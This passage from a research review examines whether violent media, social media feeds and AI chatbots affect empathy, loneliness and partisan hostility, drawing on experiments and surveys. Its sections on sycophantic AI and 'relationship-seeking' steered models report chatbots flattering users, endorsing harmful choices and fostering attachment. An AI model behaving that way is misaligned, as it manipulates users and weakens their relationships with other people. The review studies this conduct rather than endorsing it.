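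The evidence on adolescents is more mixed. Vossen and colleagues (2017) followed 943 Dutch adolescents and measured empathy separately from sympathy, meaning concern for others. Those who had seen or played more violent media later reported less sympathy, but not less empathy. This suggests that some earlier researchers had measured concern and called it empathy. In *The mediating role of sympathy in the relationship between media violence*, Vossen and Fikkers (2021) surveyed 878 adolescents three times to test whether a loss of empathy or sympathy explained how violent media might affect behaviour. Neither did, although sympathy was again more closely related to violent media than empathy.

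### From games to feeds

The game trials apply only partly to social media. A player knows that nobody is suffering, and may learn to ignore cries of pain in a game without ignoring them in the street. Someone scrolling through footage of a bombing knows that the dead are real. That could upset her more with each video, or it could dull her response to real suffering in a way that games do not. By the tenth video she may swipe past because watching is painful and she usually has no way to help, which to an observer looks the same as not caring.

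The order of posts in a feed might matter too. A clip of a grieving father may come between a recipe and a joke, leaving the viewer no time to think about him. None of the game experiments tested the effect of order.

A large experiment on Facebook gives a little evidence that feeds do not leave people numb. For one week in 2012, Adam Kramer and colleagues hid some of the emotional posts from the feeds of about 689,000 users. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly gloomier ones, and people who saw fewer gloomy posts wrote slightly more cheerful ones. So people still responded to the emotions in their feeds, though the largest effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations. Word choice is also a crude sign of feeling, and one week is too short to show whether the response wears off. A test of desensitisation would need to vary how much real suffering people see in their feeds over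 several months, then measure how they respond to someone in person.

### How social media could raise empathy

Martingano describes two ways in which time online might change empathy. If it replaces time spent with people, social skills may become "rusty". If people use it to practise those skills, they may also use them better offline. The second effect would explain the Dutch result.

Social media may build empathy by putting people in contact with others whose lives are different. A hearing teenager might follow a deaf comedian, or a city child might watch a farmer's videos about a bad harvest. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp (2008) pooled research on contact between social groups and found that it reduced prejudice partly by increasing empathy and perspective taking. But most of that contact took place in person. Watching a stranger involves less interaction than working beside one,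 and a feed may instead show people the most infuriating members of the other group.

People may also disclose more online. Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter (2009) argued that online communication strengthens adolescents' friendships by making disclosure easier. A boy who would never tell his friends at school that he is frightened about his father's operation might type it to one of them. The friend learns something about fear that the boy's face had not shown, but he gets no practice at reading faces. He could therefore become better at perspective taking without getting better at recognising emotions.

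Then he has to answer, and if he writes "it'll be fine" and gets silence, he may work out that the boy didn't want reassurance and ask about the operation instead. Haddock, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Positive Effects of Digital Technology Use by Adolescents*, cite research in which social media and cooperative games helped adolescents make friends and support one another. But they set out to find benefits, and they note that research in this field mostly correlates people's own reports. Support between friends is also not a measure of empathy.

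Disclosure and support both depend on an exchange between people who know each other. A teenager gets practice at both from an hour in a group chat, but hardly any from an hour of watching clips from strangers. A survey that measures only time on social media doesn't distinguish between these uses.

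## Do feeds ranked for engagement make people more hostile to opponents?

Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more hostility towards their political opponents than a feed in date order would have, and hostile posts make people feel slightly colder towards the other party. But when researchers switched engagement ranking on or off, users' partisan hostility did not measurably change. Only one of the large feed experiments measured empathy for opponents, and it found no significant effect.

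Hostility could harm a society even if nobody's general empathy fell. A nurse who is patient with everyone on her ward might still feel some pleasure on reading that a politician she detests has cancer. Her score on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, an empathy questionnaire, might be as high as ever, because its statements don't mention political opponents. In 2011 the psychologists Mina Cikara, Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe reviewed experiments in which people felt less for a suffering member of a rival group than for one of their own, and sometimes enjoyed the rival's misfortune. A feed could widen that gap by making rivals seem worse than they are.

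Most of the evidence concerns affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The thermometer measures warmth, which is different from empathy. A Democrat can feel cold towards Republicans yet understand why his brother votes for them, and drive him to hospital when he is ill. Another may feel mild goodwill towards Republicans because he never thinks about them. Warmth and empathy probably go together to some extent, since few people work hard to see the world as a group they despise sees it. But a two-degree change on the thermometer can't be converted into an amount of empathy.

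### How outrage spreads

In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and colleagues studied more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that carry both emotion and moral judgement, such as "shame". Each such word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets, a result that *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* uses as its starting point. At that rate, a tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets would get about 17 with three such words (10 × 1.2³). *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes that the tweets also spread more among people who shared the author's politics than among those who didn't.

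This finding was a correlation, and attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. Jason Burton and colleagues (2021) showed how easily such data can mislead by building a deliberately absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. It did at least as well as the model that counted moral-emotional words.

There is better evidence that people learn to express outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) used software to detect outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Those who got more likes and retweets for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later. The researchers found the same effect in two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, where they controlled the feedback. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, people in ideologically extreme networks, where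 outrage was already common, responded less to likes than people in moderate networks did.

Molly Crockett, the study's senior author, told the British Psychological Society that this amplification is "a clear consequence of social media's business model". Her claim goes further than the experiments, which varied likes but not ranking. People would still reward each other's outrage in a feed sorted by date, though a ranking that favours popular posts would show outraged ones to more people and so earn them more likes.

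In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Crockett and colleagues asked people who had just tweeted about politics how outraged they were. Other people who read the tweets consistently overestimated the writers' outrage, especially if they spent a lot of time following politics on social media. In further experiments, reading too much outrage into individual posts led people to believe that whole groups were more hostile and more extreme.

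This is the finding about outrage most closely related to empathy, because the readers did poorly at perspective taking. Their error may be due to the limits of short written messages more than to any lasting loss of skill, since the same readers might judge the author correctly in person. Outrage can also begin with empathy. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of moral psychology online, describes both compassion for a victim and the urge to punish whoever hurt them as instincts that feeds exploit.

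### What ranking adds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-ranking algorithm chose for 806 American users in February 2023 with those the users would have seen without it. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

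The tweets the algorithm picked were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan, and more hostile to opponents of the reader or the tweet's author, each by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75, which is large for research of this kind. After reading a tweet the algorithm picked, users felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

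Overall, users liked the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose slightly more than those in the chronological feed (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less (0.18).

Ranking feeds by what users say they want might not make users kinder to opponents either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked feeds this way, the feeds became less hostile mainly because they contained fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and users saw fewer tweets from opponents. In another version, the researchers broke ties between tweets that a user wanted equally by favoring the less hostile one. That removed much of the hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side.

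The audit measured reactions to single tweets moments after people read them, so it can't show whether the feelings lasted. It might also understate the effect of ranking, because ranking influences what appears in the chronological feed too. The algorithm had probably led some users to accounts they followed, and many of the people running those accounts had learned to write posts that it rewards.

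### Experiments that changed people's feeds

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting users for about three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. But neither their affective polarisation nor their views on political issues changed significantly.

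Two related experiments altered people's Facebook feeds, and neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* In one, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of their 23,377 participants. In the other, a different team removed reshared posts.

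Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible explanation for such results. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Because a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, they could test switching the algorithm on as well as off. Switching it on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off had no effect. People had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and they kept seeing those activists after it was switched off.

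An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could miss an effect the algorithm has already had. That may explain why the Meta experiments found no change in opinions, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of change in hostility, because even switching X's algorithm on had no detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile posts directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, ran for ten days on X in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model checked every political post for eight signs of partisan animosity or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. It flagged about one in ten posts in an ordinary feed.

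After three days without changes, the researchers moved the flagged posts far down some people's feeds, cutting the number they saw by 91 percent. In a parallel experiment, they showed other people 23 percent more of these posts. The day after the week of changes ended, people who had seen fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the true effect for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. But the two experiments gave opposite results of similar size, as we would expect if the posts were the cause, and three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. While scrolling, people also felt angrier and sadder if they were shown more of the posts, and less so if they were shown fewer, but no difference in mood remained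 in the final survey.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test so far. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that either altered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds at once or left them unchanged. The researchers tried five algorithms, three of them from a competition. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another added stories from reliable news outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties on the feeling thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40.

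| Experiment | Participants and length | Change to the feed | Effect on partisan feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months | Date order instead of ranking | None significant |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, 3 months | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | None significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, 7 weeks | Ranking switched on or off | None significant |
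| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 X users, 1 week of changes | Hostile posts moved down | 2.1° warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 X users, 1 week of changes | More hostile posts | 2.5° colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms, 6 months | Five less divisive rankings | Gap between parties 1.5° smaller |

### Why the results differ

The experiments tested different things. Piccardi and colleagues tested whether very hostile posts make people colder toward opponents, and found that they do, slightly. Guess and Gauthier tested whether a platform's ranking makes people colder than date order does. The effect of ranking depends on how much hostility it adds to a chronological feed, which already contains plenty. On X, the algorithm raised the share of political posts only from about 47 to 50 percent, a much smaller change than removing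 nearly all of the most hostile posts.

A chronological feed also changes several things at once. On Facebook, it showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes could have had opposite effects on how people felt about their opponents.

Piccardi's participants were also easier to influence. The researchers admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. People who see little political content have few hostile posts to lose from their feeds. The researchers also measured participants' feelings the next day.

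Like the trials of quitting Facebook, these experiments reached only scattered individuals. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because politicians and journalists would learn to write the posts it favoured. They also could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so their results may understate the effect. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has tested a change across a whole platform.

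A less divisive feed would not necessarily hurt a company's business much, either. People in Stray's experiment who used the new algorithms spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, perhaps because two of the algorithms filled feeds with news and opinions from accounts they did not follow.

### Warmth and empathy in the same experiment

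Stray and colleagues also asked participants how much they agreed that they found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view, and how much they agreed that it is important to try. Both questions concern perspective taking, though the second measures a value more than a skill.

The new algorithms raised the combined score by 0.012 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true effect probably lies between −0.04 and +0.07. That rules out a large gain in empathy for opponents over those months, but not one as small as the fall in polarisation, so the experiment can't show that polarisation fell without empathy rising.

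Warmth and empathy may not move together. The algorithm that added news reduced polarisation most, but had the lowest estimate for empathy (−0.049). Another, which replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, had the highest estimate for empathy (+0.058) and the smallest fall in polarisation. Chance could easily produce this pattern. But about half of the overall fall in polarisation seems to have come from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which doesn't by itself help them understand the other one.

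More encouragingly, participants became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points out of 100. This result concerns people in general and not only parties, though it doesn't measure empathy either.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees

The strongest evidence that social media harms more than attitudes comes from Germany, which took in about a million asylum seekers in 2015. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2020) studied whether anti-refugee posts on Facebook led to attacks. WTXL reported that an early draft covered 3,335 anti-refugee incidents from 2015 to early 2017 and found more attacks in towns where people used Facebook more.

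That comparison alone would prove little, because such towns might differ in many ways. So the economists also used changes over time. They counted posts about refugees each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), and in simplified form fitted this equation:

attacks = *b* × (local Facebook use × anti-refugee posts that week) + town + week + error

The "town" term removes lasting differences between places, such as poverty or a history of far-right violence, and the "week" term removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as news of a terrorist attack. Müller and Schwarz found that *b* is positive, meaning that attacks rose more in high-Facebook towns than elsewhere during weeks when the page was full of anti-refugee posts.

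A serious objection is that shocking news might both fill the AfD's page and provoke violence in towns with many angry young men, who happen to use Facebook a lot. Müller and Schwarz tested this by looking at outages. If Facebook spreads the hatred, the link should weaken when people can't get online, even though the news and the angry young men are still there. Their 2019 draft, also titled *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, reported that outages "fully undo the correlation". It also found that the link was weaker when other big news distracted people, and absent for posts that had nothing to do with refugees.

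The outage test is clever but limited. A local internet failure also cuts off news sites and messaging apps, so it can't isolate Facebook's effect. Failures of Facebook itself are better evidence, but they are rare and usually last hours, whereas the analysis uses weekly data. The economists also had no official figures for Facebook use in each town, so they relied on substitutes such as the number of locals active on the AfD's page, which may partly measure sympathy for the far right. Even a perfect test would measure the effect of Facebook as a whole rather than of engagement ranking, because people could have spread the same posts through a feed in date order.

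Evidence from Russia supports the same conclusion. The founder of VK, the country's largest social network, recruited many of its first users from his own university in St Petersburg, so VK caught on sooner in cities that had sent more students there around the time he studied there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2019) used this chance difference to compare cities. Cities where VK was more widespread had more ethnic hate crimes, but only if nationalism had already been strong there. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people who already hated minorities to find one another.

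The University of Warwick, where Schwarz worked, similarly described the German results as the spread of "already existing tensions" that might push some people to violence. Neither study measured empathy. A platform can increase attacks by stirring up or organising very few people, without much changing how everyone else feels about refugees. Surveys of average warmth or empathy would barely show that harm, however serious it was for the victims.

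## Does using AI draw people away from one another?

When regular ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, they became slightly less lonely and met slightly more people in person. This is the best evidence so far that AI keeps people apart. Trials that gave people a chatbot to talk to have mostly found no change in their loneliness or their time with others, although people who confided in a chatbot for a month became more inclined to take their next problem to it. None of these studies had empathy as a main outcome. They test an earlier step in the argument, whether a product displaces or changes contact with people.

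### How many people confide in AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the British population. Over the previous year, a third had turned to AI for emotional support, company or social contact. Some 8 percent did this every week and 4 percent every day. Of this third, 68 percent used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent used a product built for companionship. In an American survey that Shi and colleagues cite, about a quarter of people who used AI had turned to it for emotional support.

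Figures for teenagers' use of AI depend heavily on the question asked. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report that 12 percent of American teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite a survey in which roughly three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion. A teenager who has only chatted once with a Character.ai character for fun would count toward the second figure but not the first.

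Personal conversations are a very small part of what people do with AI. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3 percent of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Requests for information and help with writing each made up about 24 percent. A large share of people could still use AI for support, even if a small share of messages are about it. A woman who sends 50 messages in a week, including one about a quarrel with her sister, has turned to AI for support, but 98 percent of her messages are about something else.

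AI could therefore draw people away from one another in two ways. It could replace the friend she would have told about the quarrel, or it could answer the other 49 messages, some of which she would once have taken to a colleague or her mother.

### Giving up AI

Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when both kinds of use stop. Between May and July 2026, they paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, and randomly assigned each person to stop for either fourteen days or one. Having the comparison group stop for a day made the two groups' experiences more alike, so people were less likely to drop out or guess what the researchers hoped to find. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. One of the researchers, Robert Kraut, had studied families' first home internet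 connections in the 1990s.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. In-person interactions rose by 0.18 and social support by 0.10. Time spent socialising was not significantly higher on average, but the gap between the groups widened over time. People worked about as long as before, and neither their mood nor their general well-being changed significantly.

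An effect of 0.10 is small. A random member of the fourteen-day group would end up less lonely than a random member of the other group about 53 percent of the time.

Most participants used AI mainly for work and practical tasks, so few of them can have lost a confidant by giving it up. Their written answers suggest a more ordinary explanation. About 8 percent of the responses from the fourteen-day group described going to people for help or conversation that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Zhao and colleagues argue that small requests like this help to keep relationships going, so an assistant that can handle all of them removes a reason to get in touch. Another 9 percent of the responses mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. But 42 percent described little or no change in the person's social life, and 9 percent described a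 change that was mixed or for the worse.

The result should be treated with caution because, as in the trial of leaving Facebook, participants reported their own loneliness and contact, and they knew what they had given up. If AI crowds out company, one would also expect the heaviest daily users to gain the most from stopping, but they did not. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

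Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They may have stayed in touch with the people they had started to call. They also said they were using AI less, but ChatGPT usage records, which some participants shared, showed no significant difference. Only 442 of the original 625 participants answered this last survey.

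### Taking up a companion

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score based on questions about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. After one and two weeks, the Replika users said they wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

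People's opinions of the chatbot's effect poorly predicted their scores. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day, but seeing it as humanlike was not significantly linked to their social health. This is a reason to be wary of surveys in which users report that a companion has improved their social lives.

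With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, so the two results do not conflict.

AI companions can relieve loneliness in the short run. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. People who talked to a companion every day for a week also felt less lonely, and feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

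Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether such relief builds up over a longer period. The trial appeared first in Li's thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), and later in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another first-year student picked at random, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Texting Sam worked no better than keeping the journal. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li said the team had thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student.

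Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students also felt less negative straight after texting Sam, much as they did after texting a person, which fits De Freitas's findings. But neither Sam's empathy nor the better mood made them less lonely. A fellow student could do things that Sam couldn't, such as suggest a study group, and a third of those paired with another student swapped contact details at the end.

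The comparison slightly favoured the human partners because each pair had met briefly in the laboratory before texting. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with. Someone who is housebound or has nobody to text might get more from Sam than they did.

### One kind of AI against another

Most people who use AI are unlikely to give it up, so several teams have asked whether some ways of building or using it are better for relationships than others. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal matters, non-personal topics or anything they liked. These differences had no significant effect on any of the four main outcomes: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

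People who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT had worse outcomes, but the longer use may not have caused them, because usage time was not randomly assigned. For example, a person whose marriage is ending may talk to a chatbot for longer and also see fewer friends.

Shi and colleagues, two of whom worked on the trial, examined another of its questions, which asked participants at the start and end of the month whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for a human fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those who could talk about anything, preference for a human fell by 5.4 percent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 percent. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed non-personal topics. Since the researchers assigned topics at random, the personal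 conversations probably caused the shift.

Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones. For example, a man asks AI for help with an awkward email to his boss, mentions that he is dreading Monday, and gets a kind reply. He may never tell his friends how he felt. He now thinks better of AI as a listener, so he is more likely to confide in it next time, and each good experience strengthens the habit.

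A stated preference does not show that people have lost friendships. In the same trial, personal conversations with AI did not significantly reduce the time people spent with others. A month may have been too short for the new preference to change what people did, or they may have been glad to have another listener and kept seeing their friends as before.

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly an AI model's behavior encouraged users to form a relationship with it. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Strengthening this trait made the model joke, express feelings and show interest in the user, while weakening it made the model formal and distant. Each of the 2,028 British participants talked to one of five versions about either personal matters or government policy, for five to ten minutes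 every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the distant ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points) and keener to seek AI companionship in future (also by about 6). Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting a product more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. About 23 percent of participants showed this pattern, with roughly one additional case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one.

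Attachment and interest in future companionship both peaked at a moderate level of warmth rather than at the warmest setting. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly below that level on the same scale.

None of this measurably changed people's social health, which here combined loneliness with how many friends and relatives they could call on. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking AI was a gain of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.10. That makes a large effect over four weeks unlikely in either direction. But everyone in this comparison used AI, so it cannot show how their social health would have changed without AI.

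### When the AI always agrees

In a study of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues first asked people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. People valued understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI. A second group then discussed a problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that set out several points of view. They rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for understanding and reassurance, but rated the two about equally for practical advice.

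In a third experiment, 592 people chatted about a problem and then imagined raising it with a particular friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26).

The main trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 American adults. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI over twelve sessions, while the rest used none of the three. By the end, people in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

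People who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20), but they did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the sycophantic AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. For example, someone who has spent twenty minutes with an AI that agreed with everything she said may find her husband worse company when he only half listens.

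That explanation fits the data, though the result is less secure than the headline suggests. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the published comparison is with the neutral AI, after a second model had removed validating language from its replies. Ordinary assistants fall between the two AIs compared. The study also used topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People who ask a chatbot mainly about spreadsheets would presumably be affected less.

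People still prefer the chatbot that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people a short conversation with each of the three kinds, without labels and in random order, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

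Each of those conversations had only three exchanges, and Kirk's trial shows that a warm AI's early appeal can fade. But in the three-week trial, people felt more understood by the sycophantic AI as the sessions went on.

### A year of ordinary use

Trials of a few weeks cannot show how talking to a companion for a year affects someone. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later and to tell it more about themselves. About a quarter of the 439 (108 people) had stopped using it.

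At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, which would be about 20 minutes a day if the standard deviation of that time were two hours. People who spent less time with others also tended to have lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, but they asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether it had fallen. The heavy users may already have had fewer people to see. When the researchers controlled for people's earlier well-being and later use, they found no direct link between how intensively people used Character.AI at the start and their well-being a year later.

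Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 people in four countries every three months for a year, and 404 Media reports that higher chatbot use was associated with more loneliness. Lonelier people went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them this way went on to feel more isolated. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore reinforce each other.

The order of events makes that loop more plausible but doesn't prove it. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves abroad in January. She starts talking to a companion chatbot in February, and by June, as her friend calls less often, she feels more cut off. Her chatbot use came before her isolation, but her friend's move caused both.

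### Why the results differ

The table gives the trials' findings on loneliness and contact with people. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Trial | What it compared | Loneliness | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI, or 1 | Lower without AI (0.10) | More in-person interactions without AI (0.18) |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games, 21 days | No significant difference | No significant difference in social health |
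| Li | Chatbot, fellow student or journal, 14 days | Fell only with a fellow student | A third of those with a human partner swapped contact details |
| Fang and colleagues | Versions and uses of ChatGPT, 28 days | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or more distant AI, 4 weeks | No significant difference in social health | Part of the same score |
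| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral AI, 3 weeks | Not a main outcome | Same time with others, less satisfaction (0.20) |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared AI with. De Freitas's companion looked helpful compared with a video, while Li's looked no better than a journal and worse than a fellow student. In ordinary life, what people would do instead of using AI varies from person to person and from night to night. An hour with a chatbot reduces a man's contact with others if he would otherwise have phoned his brother, but not if he would have watched television alone.

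Most of these trials could not have detected much displacement, because they asked people to add only five or ten minutes of AI to their day, which a person can do without cancelling anything. Zhao and colleagues instead had people who already used AI regularly stop using it, and left them free to decide what to do instead. That is a better test of displacement, and it is the one that found people had more contact with others when they stopped using AI.

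The kind of AI matters too. Someone who gives up an assistant has to find another way to fix a spreadsheet, which may mean asking a colleague. Giving up a companion means losing a listener, and the person might either call a friend or just feel worse. Zhao's result is little evidence about giving up companions, since a fifth of participants had never used AI for social purposes. Likewise, Guingrich and Graziano's finding about Replika, a companion app, does not show that assistants are harmless.

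The participants are also unusual. Zhao and colleagues accepted only volunteers who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would have found it hardest to stop. In most of the other trials, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot on a schedule. People who seek one out on their own late at night may respond differently. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with weaker social networks were more affected by sycophantic AI.

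Dropout can create or hide an effect. In Zhao's trial, 14 percent of the fourteen-day group and 26 percent of the one-day group did not finish. Suppose the people who left had ended up less lonely than those who stayed, by 0.3 standard deviations in both groups. Losing more of these people would make the one-day group look lonelier by comparison, and this alone would produce a gap of about 0.035 (0.3 × 0.117), a third of the reported effect. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their results to allow for uneven dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting can only correct for differences the researchers had measured.

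The Character.AI panel lost a far larger share of its participants, 63 percent, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were both less likely to return. Heavy users with high well-being may therefore be underrepresented among the 439 who did, which would make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but it has the same limitation.

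### The closest measures to empathy

Even firm evidence that AI makes people lonelier would not show that it makes them less empathic, because loneliness and empathy can rise together. American students rated their own empathy higher in the years when loneliness was higher.

Li and colleagues analysed what the students wrote and found that they expressed far less empathy to Sam, the chatbot, than to a human partner. This is unsurprising, since Sam had no exams or homesickness for them to sympathise with. But if people maintain their empathy by using it, time with a chatbot gives them less practice than the same time spent texting a classmate. The trial did not test whether the students' empathy towards other people changed afterwards.

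Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether sycophantic AI turns users against people they have fallen out with in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

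## Does AI make people less willing or less able to empathise?

People are less willing to make amends after a quarrel if a chatbot took their side than if it criticised them. They are also less willing to comfort someone who has already had support from an AI. Both findings are about willingness, which researchers measured during the experiments. Sherry Turkle's stronger claim, that people lose the ability to empathise, is almost untested.

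### How the skill might decay

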